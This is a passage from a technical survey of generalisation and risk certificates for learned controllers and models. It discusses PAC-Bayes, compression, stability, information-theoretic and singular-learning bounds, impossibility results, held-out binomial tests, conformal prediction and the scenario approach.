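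The importance weights are a more serious problem. The current policy collects the rollouts, but the certificate covers the adjusted distribution. PB-SAC therefore weights each rollout by its probability under a policy from the adjusted distribution, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The proof assumes that changing step h of one rollout changes the estimated return by at most γ^(h−1) × R/n, which is correct without weights. But a rollout's weight is a product over all its steps, so changing only the last action can reduce the weight to almost 0 and remove the whole rollout from the estimate. The estimate could then fall by up to 99R/n, while the proof allows a change of about 0.007R/n for the last of 500 steps. Zitouni and colleagues assume that weighted rewards stay within the same range as ordinary ones, which limits the size of the rewards but doesn't rule out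 this effect.

They also cap the weights, and prove that a cap can only make the certificate more conservative, because it lowers the weights of rollouts whose returns are never negative. The software instead uses softmax weights, which are rescaled relative to one another so that each lies between 0 and 1. The proof for capped weights does not cover softmax weights, although the paper states that they are conservative too. For example, softmax could raise a rollout's true weight of 0.001 to 0.01, overstating its contribution tenfold.

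Collecting new rollouts with policies drawn from the adjusted distribution would make the weights unnecessary. The distance term would also be unnecessary, because these rollouts would not have been used to choose the distribution. The rollouts that PB-SAC sets aside for its certificate are already kept out of that choice.

The confidence level applies to each certificate separately. A run of one million steps produces about 50 certificates, each of which may be wrong with probability up to 0.1, so on average up to five may be wrong. This does not affect an assessor who decides beforehand to use only the last certificate. Engineers who choose the version of the policy with the best certificate need all 50 to hold at once. Setting δ to 0.002 for each certificate achieves this, and increases the margin by 57% if the distance is 0 and by less otherwise.

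Even a fully valid certificate would cover only new rollouts in the environment where the policy trained. A certificate for HalfCheetah applies to the same simulated body on the same flat ground, with different random starting positions and actions. It bounds the average return, which mainly rewards forward movement, but not how often the body falls or breaks something. To cover other bodies or terrains, engineers would have to sample a new environment for every rollout.

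## Compression, stability, information and singular learning theory

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the capacity of a network with a measure of how far training moved it from a prior. Theorists have proposed four other replacements: the number of bits needed to describe the trained network, the influence of a single training example on it, the information its weights hold about the training data, and the shape of the region of weights that fit the data. Such a quantity helps an assessor only if it gives a bound below 1 for a real network and someone can compute it without knowing the environment distribution.

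### The description-length bound

The union bound for a list of K policies gives each policy an equal share, δ/K, of the permitted failure probability. The shares don't have to be equal. Suppose the engineers fix a code before they see any data. The code assigns a string of bits to each policy, and no string is the beginning of another. Let C(π) be the length of the string for policy π. Kraft's inequality, a standard result in coding theory, states that the sum of 2^(−C(π)) over all policies is at most 1. The bound follows in three steps:

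1. Give each policy the share δ × 2^(−C(π)).
2. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each policy with its own share in place of δ.
3. Add up the shares. They come to at most δ, so all the inequalities hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

R(π) ≤ R̂(π) + √( (C(π) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The list of policies can now be infinite, because only the length of the chosen policy's string matters. The result is equivalent to a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior gives more probability to policies with shorter strings.

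For a gap of 0.1, each bit used to describe the controller requires about 35 environments. The example network has 71,682 weights, which take about 2.3 million bits at 32 bits per weight, so it needs the 80 million environments calculated earlier. If a code could describe the trained network in 2,000 bits, about 70,000 environments would be enough. With 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the description can be at most 22 bits long. Choosing one of Majumdar's 50 steering rules takes 5.6 bits.

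Unlike bounds based on capacity, this bound distinguishes a network that has learned from one that has memorised. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten categories contains a description of those labels, which almost always takes about 166,000 bits. The formula then gives a gap of at least 1.07, so the bound is vacuous. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description.

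Anything the engineers fix before seeing the data adds nothing to the description length, including the architecture, the random starting weights and any weights trained on other data. Sanae Lotfi, Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues used this in 2022 for image classifiers. They trained a small set of coordinates, each shifting all the weights along a fixed random direction, and then rounded the coordinates to a few values. In 2024 they extended the approach to language models. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, credit them with non-vacuous bounds for models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2, but object that these bounds cover compressed versions and that nobody controls how far those differ from the originals. An assessor can avoid this problem by certifying the compressed network and allowing only that version to be installed,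 although heavy compression can produce poor models.

### Language models trained with verifiable rewards

Compression has also produced bounds for large networks trained by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes an answer, a program checks it, and correct answers earn a reward. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, computed bounds for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. Their method has three stages:

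1. They train a "teacher" by reinforcement learning. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts an adapter, a set of smaller matrices added to them.
2. They train a "student", which has the same frozen weights but a much smaller adapter of 3,984 numbers. It learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word) in answers that the student itself writes.
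3. They round the 3,984 numbers to five values and encode the result.

A model's answers are partly random, which adds a second source of error. Zhu and colleagues handle it by drawing the random numbers in advance, with the Gumbel method described earlier. With m training questions, k answers to each, and a reward of 0 or 1, the model's true accuracy is at least its measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√k) × √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

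The term 2 ln C pays for marking where the string ends. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 questions with 64 answers each, and a further term allows for this subsampling. With their δ of 0.05, the formulas give these total deductions:

| Task | Training questions | Description (bits) | Deduction from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points |
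| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points |

These figures agree with the reported gaps of 6 to 11 points between the students' accuracy and the bounds. The bounds were 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy, so they establish that training improved accuracy on new questions. The bounds apply only to the students, which kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small adapter by reinforcement learning without a teacher, the bounds were 15% lower on average. A standard adapter on the same model gave vacuous bounds.

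The calculation's only assumption about the true distribution is that the questions are independent draws from it. Zhu and colleagues tried ten levels of rounding and reported the tightest bound, adding four bits to the description to account for this choice. However, the subsampling term assumes that the model was chosen independently of the 4,096 questions. If the same questions were used to compare all ten versions, that term is slightly too generous and should rise by about 0.6 points.

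As with the PAC-Bayes bounds for controllers, a fresh sample would give a better bound. Zhu and colleagues prove a second theorem for questions that were not used to choose the model, and its bound does not depend on description length. With 4,096 such questions, the deduction is 2.4 points.

The size of the description is the most encouraging part for a controller. A policy that needed 3,426 bits on top of a fixed pretrained network would require about 120,000 independent environments for a gap of 0.1. At five seconds per flight, that is about a week of flying, compared with 98 years for the VC bound. But the environments must be independent, and building 120,000 obstacle courses would take far longer than flying through them, so in practice they would have to be simulated. Nobody has yet shown that a flying policy can be compressed this far.

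### A bound claimed for unmodified networks

Than and Phan claim to have removed the need for compression. They divide the input space into 200 regions, count how many training images fall into each, and add a penalty based on those counts to the training error. Their stated assumptions are independent data, a bounded loss, and regions chosen independently of the model and the training set. For 30 networks trained on ImageNet, some with more than 600 million parameters, every bound was non-vacuous. For example, ConvNeXt Large had a training error of 3.8%, a test error of 15.6% and a bound of 30.3%, which they claim holds with 95% confidence.

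In their best results, the penalty added to the training error is 26.5 points for every network, because the formula depends on the model only through its training error. A lookup table that stored all 1.28 million training images with their labels would have zero training error and so receive an error bound of 26.5%, although it would fail on almost every new image.

The Inception network that fitted 95.2% of its random ImageNet labels is a real counterexample, because it meets all the theorem's stated assumptions but exceeds the error bound. Changing the labels doesn't move any image to another region, so the penalty would stay the same and the bound would be about 31%. The true error is 99.9%, since no classifier can predict a random label among 1,000 categories more than 0.1% of the time on average.

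The proof appears to fail at its first step. It fixes the trained model and then treats the training images in each region as independent draws, on which the model's expected loss equals its true loss in that region. This would be correct for a model chosen without those images, but the trained model was chosen to do well on them. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to a policy on its own training fields is the same mistake. The published percentages are therefore not valid certificates for these networks.

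Computing the bound from images the model never saw could repair the argument, but the repaired bound would have little use, because Hoeffding's inequality on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images adds a margin of only about 0.5 percentage points. That margin holds only if nobody used those images to choose the network.

### Stability when one training example changes

A learning algorithm can memorise little if its output barely depends on any single training example. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant s if replacing any one example, in any training set, changes the trained model's loss on any input by at most s.

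The average gap between true and empirical risk is then at most s. Suppose a new obstacle field replaces one of the training fields and the policy is retrained. Stability ensures that the policy's cost in the new field changes by at most s. The new field is now a training field like any other, so the cost after retraining is, on average, the ordinary training cost. The proof does not use the number of weights, and *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (2013) points out that Bousquet and Elisseeff's original theorem on uniform stability does not involve VC dimension.

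A guarantee for one particular sample needs a stronger argument. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) notes that the original high-probability margin grows as (s + 1/n) × √(n ln(1/δ)), which is useless once s reaches about 1/√n, and improves it to √((s + 1/n) ln(1/δ)). With 10,000 examples, s = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and the unstated constants set to 1, the margin falls from 2.17 to 0.22. Later work reduced it to roughly s + 1/√n, or 0.02 in this case, and *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) proved that only logarithmic factors could still be improved. Using any of these bounds still requires finding s for a real training run.

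Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer did this in 2016 for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each randomly chosen example. Their proof runs the algorithm on two training sets that differ in one example, using the same random choices for both. At most steps, both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth, and the steps are small enough, such an update cannot move the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n the step uses the differing example, and then the distance grows by at most 2αL, where α is the step size and L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. After T steps, this gives

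s ≤ 2L²αT / n

With L = 1 and α = 0.01, one pass through the data gives s = 0.02 and ten passes give s = 0.2. After fifty passes, the bound is vacuous. For a fixed step size and number of passes, collecting more data does not reduce s, because T grows in proportion to n.

Neural network losses are not convex, so even when both runs use the same example, an update can multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + αβ, where β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If αβ is 0.01, a thousand steps can enlarge a difference by a factor of about 21,000. Hardt and colleagues controlled this growth by shrinking the steps as c/t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant. Their limit on s then grows roughly as T^q/n, with q = βc/(1 + βc). Engineers rarely reduce step sizes that quickly, and a ReLU network has no finite β because its slope jumps.

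More recent results for gradient descent, such as those in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (2022), give sharp limits but still assume a convex loss. Than and Phan report that stability bounds are typically vacuous for modern networks. In principle, the limit on s requires no knowledge of the true distribution, but L and β are worst cases over all weights and inputs, and nobody can measure them for a large network. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because β must also cover how strongly each flight reacts to a change in the weights.

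Some definitions require stability only on typical data. This avoids the earlier difficulty with random labels, but checking whether an algorithm meets such a definition requires knowing which data are typical.

### Information in the weights about the data

Stability considers the worst effect of one example. An alternative is to measure how much the weights reveal about the whole training set on average. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved in 2017 that, for costs between 0 and 1,

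average gap between true and empirical risk ≤ √( I(S; W) / (2n) )

Here I(S; W) is the mutual information between the sample S and the trained weights W, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). It is 0 if training ignores the data. If training selects one of 50 policies, I(S; W) is at most ln 50, or about 3.9, so with 1,000 environments the average gap is at most 4.4 percentage points.

The formula resembles a PAC-Bayes bound because mutual information is the average distance from a particular prior to the posterior. That prior is the distribution of weights obtained by repeatedly drawing a new sample and training on it. It minimises the average distance, but computing it requires the true environment distribution, whereas PAC-Bayes allows any prior that the engineers can write down.

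Estimating the information from experiments is hardly feasible. Each complete training run, on a fresh set of environments, provides one observation of a vector with 71,682 components. After 1,000 runs, the engineers would have 1,000 different vectors, whether the weights contained ten units of information about the sample or a million. If training is deterministic and the weights are real numbers, the mutual information is usually infinite, because a single real number can encode a whole data set. Adding noise during training makes it finite but somewhat reduces performance.

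Even knowing the value would not be enough to certify a particular controller. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) class bounds of this kind as guarantees in expectation. These describe the average case, so they would not show a team that its own sample was misleading.

Later versions are easier to compute. They take n pairs of environments, toss a coin to choose which member of each pair goes into training, and measure how well the trained network's outputs reveal the coin tosses. This quantity is always finite, and an assessor can estimate it from the network's behaviour without looking at its weights. However, the method requires n extra environments that were not used in training, and an assessor who has those can instead fly the drone in them and apply Hoeffding's inequality.

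### Watanabe's learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory starts from the fact that many different weights can make a network compute the same function. It replaces the number of weights with a measure of how large the region of good weights is.

Consider two models with two weights, a and b, each between 0 and 1, where the correct output is always 0. The first outputs ax₁ + bx₂, and its excess loss (the amount above the lowest possible loss) is a² + b² for suitably scaled inputs. The second is a tiny network with two layers that outputs abx, and its excess loss is (ab)². Only one setting of the first model is perfect, a = b = 0. The second is perfect whenever either weight is 0. The table gives the share of all weight settings whose excess loss is below ε:

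| ε | Loss a² + b² | Loss (ab)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

As ε becomes small, this share shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors, where λ is the learning coefficient. λ is 1 for the first model, whose share falls a hundredfold from row to row, and 1/2 for the second. It is d/2 in an ordinary statistical model with d weights, where only one setting is best and the loss rises in every direction away from it. Networks can have much lower values because whole curves or surfaces of weights are equally good.

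A Bayesian learner averages its predictions over all possible weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Watanabe proved that its excess loss is about λ/n on average when the number of observations, n, is large. This suggests why networks with many weights can learn from little data. In the example, both models have two weights, but the second needs half as many observations to reach the same excess loss.

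Calculating λ exactly requires the true distribution and difficult algebraic geometry. Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed a local estimate in 2023. They start from the trained weights and take many small random steps that favour low training loss, with a restraining force that keeps the weights nearby. The estimate is (n/ln n) times the average rise in the training loss. If the trained network lies in a broad, flat region, the loss hardly rises and the estimate is low. With 10,000 examples and an average rise of 0.05, it would be about 54. An ordinary model with as many weights as the example network would have a λ of 35,841.

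The local estimate needs only the training data, but it does not bound the risk. Watanabe's formula holds as n goes to infinity, and it gives no sample size beyond which the remaining terms are negligible. It also describes a Bayesian learner's logarithmic loss averaged over samples, whereas an assessor wants to bound the crash rate of one policy trained by gradient descent on one sample. The random steps may also miss part of the region of good weights, and the estimate depends on the chosen step size and restraining force.

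PAC-Bayes theory shows what a finite-sample version would require. If the posterior is the prior restricted to the region of weights with low training loss, its distance from the prior is the negative logarithm of that region's prior probability. For regions the size of those in the middle row of the table, the distance is 9.5 for the first model and 2.9 for the second. A large region therefore gives a tight, valid bound. But the bound requires a proven minimum size for the region, and sampling from the prior is not a practical way to establish one for a network with tens of thousands of weights, because the samples would almost never land in the region. The learning coefficient describes how fast the region shrinks as the loss limit falls, but not how large it is.

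### Why no bound is tight for every algorithm

Perhaps a better measure than any of these four is still waiting to be found. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that no measure can be tight in all cases. Their first result has three premises:

1. The bound is calculated only from the training set, the trained model and the class of possible models.
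2. The bound should be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution that some model in the class can label perfectly.
3. The setting is overparameterised, which they define to mean that no algorithm can learn all of these distributions from n examples. For a class with VC dimension d, it is enough that n is at most d/2.

Any such estimate misses the true error by about 1/8 or more in many cases. For example, a class of models might be able to label a set of 1,000 photographs in every possible way. An algorithm receives the correct labels of 500 photographs and returns a model that reproduces all of them. If the model also happens to match the true labels of the other 500, its error is 0. If those labels are unrelated to the model's answers, it is wrong on about half of them, which gives an error of about 25% over the whole set. The training set and the model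 are identical in both cases, so the estimate must be identical too, and it misses one of the two errors by at least 12.5 points. A valid upper bound must be at least 25%, so it is loose when the true error is 0.

The failures extend beyond a few contrived cases. Any estimate either misjudges simple algorithms when they make no errors, or is wrong for about half of all combinations of algorithm and distribution. The same ambiguity applies to a controller even with a perfect simulator, because nobody knows which fields it will encounter beyond those already sampled.

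The argument relies on not knowing why the algorithm returned that model. The second result therefore drops the first premise and allows the bound to use a complete description of the algorithm. It assumes instead that the algorithm learns one group of tasks well, and that small samples from those tasks often look the same as samples from another group. When a sample from the second group looks like one from the first, the algorithm treats it as a task from the first group and gets it wrong, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

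The clearest example uses parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain bits of the input is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns a parity function has an error of either 0 or 50%. Gastpar and colleagues consider learners that favour a particular set of parity functions and succeed whenever the true function belongs to it. For each such learner, any estimate of its error is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 14%. In a similar problem with eleven possible labels, the error is either 0 or about 91%, and any estimate is off by about 45 points with probability above 40%. Choosing between the two possible errors by coin toss would be wrong half the time. Neural networks can represent parity functions, and some can learn them by gradient descent, so the result applies to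 at least some networks.

### What escapes the impossibility results

Both results concern bounds calculated from the training set, so they do not apply to bounds calculated from held-out data. Gastpar and colleagues accept that a validation set can always bound the error but, like Nagarajan, do not regard this as an explanation of generalisation.

A bound can also be tight if it relies on an assumption about the distribution. *PAC-Chernoff Bounds* proves a bound that is perfectly tight for any algorithm that fits its training data exactly, even when the model is overparameterised. This bound depends on the true distribution, which a manufacturer doesn't know, so such a result can explain why a network generalises but does not provide a number for a safety case.

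The remaining option is to make an assumption about the algorithm. A follow-up paper, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), shows that a tight bound exists whenever removing several training examples hardly changes the algorithm's loss. It also proves that certain preferences among models make an algorithm unstable and rule out tight bounds. In one theorem, the algorithm always picks a model from a preferred set when one fits the data, and the set contains roughly 2^n functions that are nearly unrelated to one another. Any estimate then misses the true error by almost 25 percentage points in about 16% of cases. The paper leaves open whether any single quantity is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound. Its positive theorem shows that a bound exists, but the stability of a deep network is still difficult to measure.

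The impossibility results also do not rule out a bound that is small in one particular case. The compression bound for Zhu and colleagues' students is valid for every distribution and happened to be within 11 points of their measured accuracy. It would have been loose for a student that performed equally well but had a long description. An assessor only needs a small bound for the controller under review, and can calculate the bound to check that it is small. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge this view and the objection that their definition of overparameterisation may not fit the cases of practical interest. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound for overparameterised models state which distributions or algorithms it is meant to be tight for.

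### Soft preferences for simplicity

Some theorists doubt that deep learning needs a new theory of generalisation. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, considers three supposedly puzzling facts: networks can fit noise and still predict well, test error can fall again as models grow past the point of fitting the training data perfectly, and models with far more parameters than examples succeed. He argues that other kinds of model behave the same way, and that PAC-Bayes and bounds for countable lists of hypotheses, such as the description-length bound, already explain this behaviour.

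Wilson's central idea is the soft inductive bias, which combines a flexible class of models with a mild preference for simpler models among those that fit the data. The classical advice was instead to prevent overfitting by restricting the class. Wilson's approach can work because a model with a 2,000-bit description has the same description-length bound whether the class contains a thousand other models or infinitely many. The learner can therefore fit a complicated pattern when the data require it, and the bound loosens only in that case. On random labels, the same learner produces a model with a long description and a vacuous bound.

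Wilson considers deep networks distinctive in some respects, including their ability to learn useful representations of their inputs and perform well on a wide range of problems.

Wilson's position is compatible with the impossibility results, because a preference for simplicity helps only if the problems that occur in the world have simple solutions. Most possible labellings of the 1,000 photographs have no short description, and for those labellings a learner that favours short descriptions would do no better than chance on the unlabelled half. Wilson therefore differs from Gastpar and colleagues mainly over what an explanation must provide. Wilson accepts a bound that is small for the models and data that occur in practice, while Gastpar and colleagues want the assumption about the data stated as part of the theorem.

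A manufacturer can use the description-length bound without settling this question, because the bound remains valid when the world is complicated, though it becomes loose. But networks' general tendency towards simple solutions does not give a numerical bound for any particular controller. The manufacturer still has to produce a short description of the trained policy and collect about 35 independent environments for every bit of it to bring the gap down to 0.1.

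## Testing a frozen policy on fresh samples

Bounds based on capacity, PAC-Bayes and compression all include a penalty for judging a policy on the environments that trained it. Engineers can avoid this penalty by freezing the policy after training and running it in new environments. The resulting limit on its failure rate does not depend on the number of weights or on how training found them. For the example network with 71,682 weights, a VC bound needed about 617 million training environments to bring the gap down to 0.1, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for the frozen network with 231 fresh ones. An assessor can therefore use fresh environments to bound a deep controller's risk even when its capacity makes it hard to certify from training data.

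### The exact binomial bound

When every run either fails or succeeds, running a frozen policy in n independent environments is like tossing a biased coin n times, and the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. Clopper and Pearson used this in 1934 to derive a tighter limit than Hoeffding's. For k failures in n environments, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each possible failure rate p, calculate the probability of k or fewer failures.
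2. Rule out every p for which this probability is below δ.
3. Take the largest p that remains as the upper limit.

In symbols, the limit is the largest p for which

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≥ δ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i environments out of n. The procedure rules out the true failure rate only if the policy has an unusually lucky test, which happens with probability at most δ. If there are no failures, the sum is just (1 − p)ⁿ and the limit is about ln(1/δ)/n.

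The table gives upper limits on the failure rate after 1,000 environments, with δ = 0.01. The Chernoff bound is the kl formula from the PAC-Bayes section without the distance term or the factor 2√n. The last column gives the PAC-Bayes bound in its best case, where the posterior equals the prior.

| Failures in 1,000 | Exact binomial | Chernoff | Hoeffding | PAC-Bayes, distance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
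| 0 | 0.46% | 0.46% | 4.8% | 0.87% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 5.8% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 6.8% | 7.4% | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| 88 | 11.1% | 11.8% | 13.6% | 13.0% |

Hoeffding's inequality is loosest when failures are rare, the case that matters most for safety. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends the exact bound over the common method of reporting an average plus or minus two standard errors. After a test with no failures, the estimated standard error is 0, so the common method would imply that the policy never fails.

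Langford describes the procedure as a game between a learner and a verifier. The learner must commit to a classifier without knowing the test examples. The verifier then draws the examples and calculates the bound, and doesn't need to know anything about the learner's methods. According to Langford, the only unverifiable assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution.

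### PAC-Bayes and held-out bounds on equal data

Majumdar and colleagues used 1,000 training environments to obtain a PAC-Bayes upper limit of 12.1% on the collision rate of their simulated ground vehicle, and estimated the true rate at 8.8%. A test in 1,000 fresh environments with 88 collisions would give an upper limit of 11.1%, but training and testing would then take 2,000 environments in total.

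To compare the methods on equal data, suppose the team had used 500 environments to choose the steering rules and another 500 to test them. The rules they chose from 500 environments had an estimated collision rate of 8.4%. At that rate, the test would produce 42 collisions and the exact limit would be 11.7%, so the two methods give nearly the same limit for this short list of rules.

PAC-Bayes compares less well with held-out testing for the grasping network. Using 2,000 training objects, it guaranteed a success rate of 70.6%. If the team had trained on 1,000 of those objects and tested on the rest, a 74% success rate in the test would have given the same guarantee. The network trained on all 2,000 succeeded on 82% of new objects, so one trained on half as many could have done several points worse and still received a higher guarantee.

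Langford found a similar pattern with support vector machines, an older type of classifier, on eight data sets of 145 to 1,428 examples. He held out 30% of each data set to compute the exact bound. The PAC-Bayes bound was informative but looser than the exact bound, even when he used all the data for training.

Holding data back does the most harm when data is scarce. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) compared the methods on artificial classification tasks with 30 to 60 examples each. To make each method's bounds as tight as possible, they trained neural networks on 80,000 such tasks to produce the learning algorithm, the prior and the form of the PAC-Bayes bound. They then averaged each method's bounds, at 90% confidence, over 1,024 further tasks.

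The tightest bounds came from training on 40% of the examples and applying the exact binomial bound to the other 60%. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff bound on held-out data, but not as tight as the exact one. Foong and colleagues give a theoretical reason by proving that a broad family of PAC-Bayes bounds can at best reduce to the Chernoff bound when the posterior equals the prior, and the Chernoff bound is looser than the exact one. For example, with one error in 18 test examples, the Chernoff bound on the error rate is 24% and the exact bound is 20%.

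However, at the same 40% split, the classifiers with the tightest guarantees had roughly double the true error of the PAC-Bayes classifiers, which had learned from all the examples. A manufacturer with only 30 surveyed warehouses would likewise have to choose between a better controller and better evidence about it, whereas one that can generate thousands of environments can have both.

### Certificates for predicted returns

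PAC-Bayes can also be applied to data collected after training. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, did this for REDQ, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains one policy network and ten critics. They trained policies for 300,000 steps on five walking and running tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Ant, Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d. They then froze each policy and recorded 100 validation episodes, and another 100 to check the results.

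The certificate covers a second neural network, which predicts the discounted return that the frozen policy will earn. Its loss is the squared difference between predicted and actual return. Tasdighi and colleagues bound this loss with recursive PAC-Bayes, a method from 2024 that splits the validation data into portions and trains a sequence of predictors. Each predictor serves as the prior for the next, and its expected loss breaks down as

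loss of new predictor = (loss of new predictor − κ × loss of old predictor) + κ × loss of old predictor

where κ is a number below 1. A PAC-Bayes bound covers the difference in brackets, and the previous round has already bounded the last term. Suppose, for illustration, that the first predictor's loss is at most 0.20, κ is 0.5, and the bound on the difference is 0.03 in each round. The limit falls to 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.13 after one further round and to 0.095 after two. The difference is easier to bound than the loss itself because two good predictors tend to make similar errors on the same data, so it varies less.

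With δ = 0.025, six rounds generally gave the tightest bounds. On Humanoid, these bounds were about as tight as non-recursive bounds using twice as much data. For well-trained policies, the recursive bounds had a correlation above 0.9 with measured test errors in almost all environments.

A low value means that the policy's return is predictable, not that the policy is safe. A Humanoid policy that fell over at the same moment in every episode would have a very predictable return and could receive an excellent certificate. Counting falls in the same episodes would give an assessor a more relevant limit. If the robot never fell in 100 episodes, the exact binomial bound at δ = 0.025 would put an upper limit of 3.6% on its probability of falling in an episode.

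The certificate also relies on the data points being independent. Tasdighi and colleagues thin the recorded states from each episode to reduce the correlation between them, but this does not guarantee independence. They tested only in simulation and name moving to a physical robot as the next major step.

### Two sources of uncertainty: tasks and rollouts

Even when the average failure rate is bounded, a policy may always fail in one type of environment. Testing the policy several times in each environment makes it possible to bound how common such environments are. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, ICML 2026) provides a guarantee of this kind. Its "tasks" are whole environments, which may differ in physics, goals or starting conditions.

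The engineers first choose a required performance level B, such as a success rate of 95%. The quantity to bound is the probability that a new task is one on which the policy meets this level. Nobody can observe directly whether a task qualifies, because the success rate on each task is itself an estimate from a limited number of rollouts. The method therefore has two stages:

1. For each of n sampled tasks, calculate a lower limit on the policy's success rate that is wrong with probability at most β.
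2. Count the tasks whose lower limit is below B, and use this count to bound the share of all tasks on which the policy falls short.

Suppose the drone makes 1,000 flights in each of 200 warehouses, with β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01. In a warehouse where 980 flights succeed, the lower limit is 95.8%, so the warehouse qualifies. If all 200 qualify, the theorem guarantees that the drone reaches a 95% success rate in at least 92.9% of warehouses.

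If the true success rates were known, 200 qualifying warehouses would guarantee 97.7%. The theorem's guarantee is almost five points lower because it allows for some of the 200 lower limits being wrong. In this example the theorem tolerates two wrong limits, and it divides δ by 201 so that engineers can choose the tolerance after seeing the data.

A simpler argument gives a better result for these numbers. Setting β to 0.000025 keeps the chance that any of the 200 limits is wrong to at most 0.005. The remaining 0.005 can then go to the exact binomial bound on the number of unsuitable warehouses. The resulting guarantee covers 97.4% of warehouses, while the lower limit for the warehouse with 980 successes drops only to 95.6%.

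Schnitzer and colleagues tested their method on a grid world, two simulated running robots with varying mass and size, and a navigation task with varying instructions. They compared the certificates with estimates from ten million trajectories per environment. The certified levels were valid in all cases and closely followed the estimates, particularly where the policy was reliable on most tasks. The theorem needs no more data for a robot with many joints than for a grid world, because it uses only the results of the rollouts.

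For tasks without a time limit, the method requires that the score never falls as a rollout continues. Reaching a goal meets this condition because nothing that happens later can undo it. A drone that has flown safely for an hour may still crash, so collision avoidance does not meet the condition, and a guarantee about it needs a fixed flight time.

The number of sampled tasks remains the main constraint on the guarantee. Flying a million times in each of the 200 warehouses would give almost exact success rates for those warehouses, but the guarantee still could not cover more than 97.7% of all warehouses. Schnitzer and colleagues leave for future work the case where deployment tasks come from a different distribution than the test tasks, such as when a policy is tested in simulation and then used on physical tasks.

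### Conformal prediction

The bounds so far are used to pass or fail a finished policy. Conformal prediction instead uses fresh samples to set a safety margin inside the controller. It uses past errors to compute a limit that the next error will exceed with at most a chosen probability.

Suppose the drone shares a warehouse with forklifts, and a neural network predicts their movements. The engineers record 99 flights, note the largest prediction error in each, and sort the errors. If the 95th smallest is 0.6 metres, the drone's planner keeps 0.6 metres away from every predicted position, in addition to the space the vehicles occupy. The next flight's largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among the old ones, so it exceeds 0.6 metres with probability at most 5%. This bound holds however bad the network is, although a bad network leads to a large margin and an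 overcautious drone.

The 5% is an average over possible sets of 99 recorded flights and over the next flight. With an unlucky set of recordings, the true rate of larger errors can be higher, and there is about a 2.5% chance that it is above 10%. Engineers who want a guarantee for their own sample can use the largest of the 99 errors instead. The probability that more than 5% of future flights have a larger error than that is 0.6%.

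The argument also requires future errors to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. This may fail once the drone starts using the margin, because the forklift drivers may react to its new path.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, note that conformal prediction is already used in robotics for collision avoidance and for plans expressed in language. They object that the limits it produces don't measure how bad the cases beyond them are. An error of 0.7 metres and one of 7 metres both count as exceeding the margin.

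### The scenario approach

Engineers can also use one sample both to design a controller and to bound its risk, if the design problem is simple enough. In the scenario approach, they collect N situations and find the best design that works in all of them. If the design has d adjustable numbers and the optimisation problem is convex, then the probability that the design fails in more than a fraction ε of new situations is at most

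Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) of C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

For example, suppose a drone must fly down a corridor using ten sideways commands fixed in advance. The engineers record 1,000 sequences of gusts and look for the lowest-energy commands that keep the drone off the walls in all 1,000. If the drone's position depends linearly on the commands and the gusts, this is a convex problem with ten adjustable numbers. Setting the formula equal to 0.01 gives ε = 1.9%. So with 99% confidence, new gusts will push the drone into a wall on at most 1.9% of flights.

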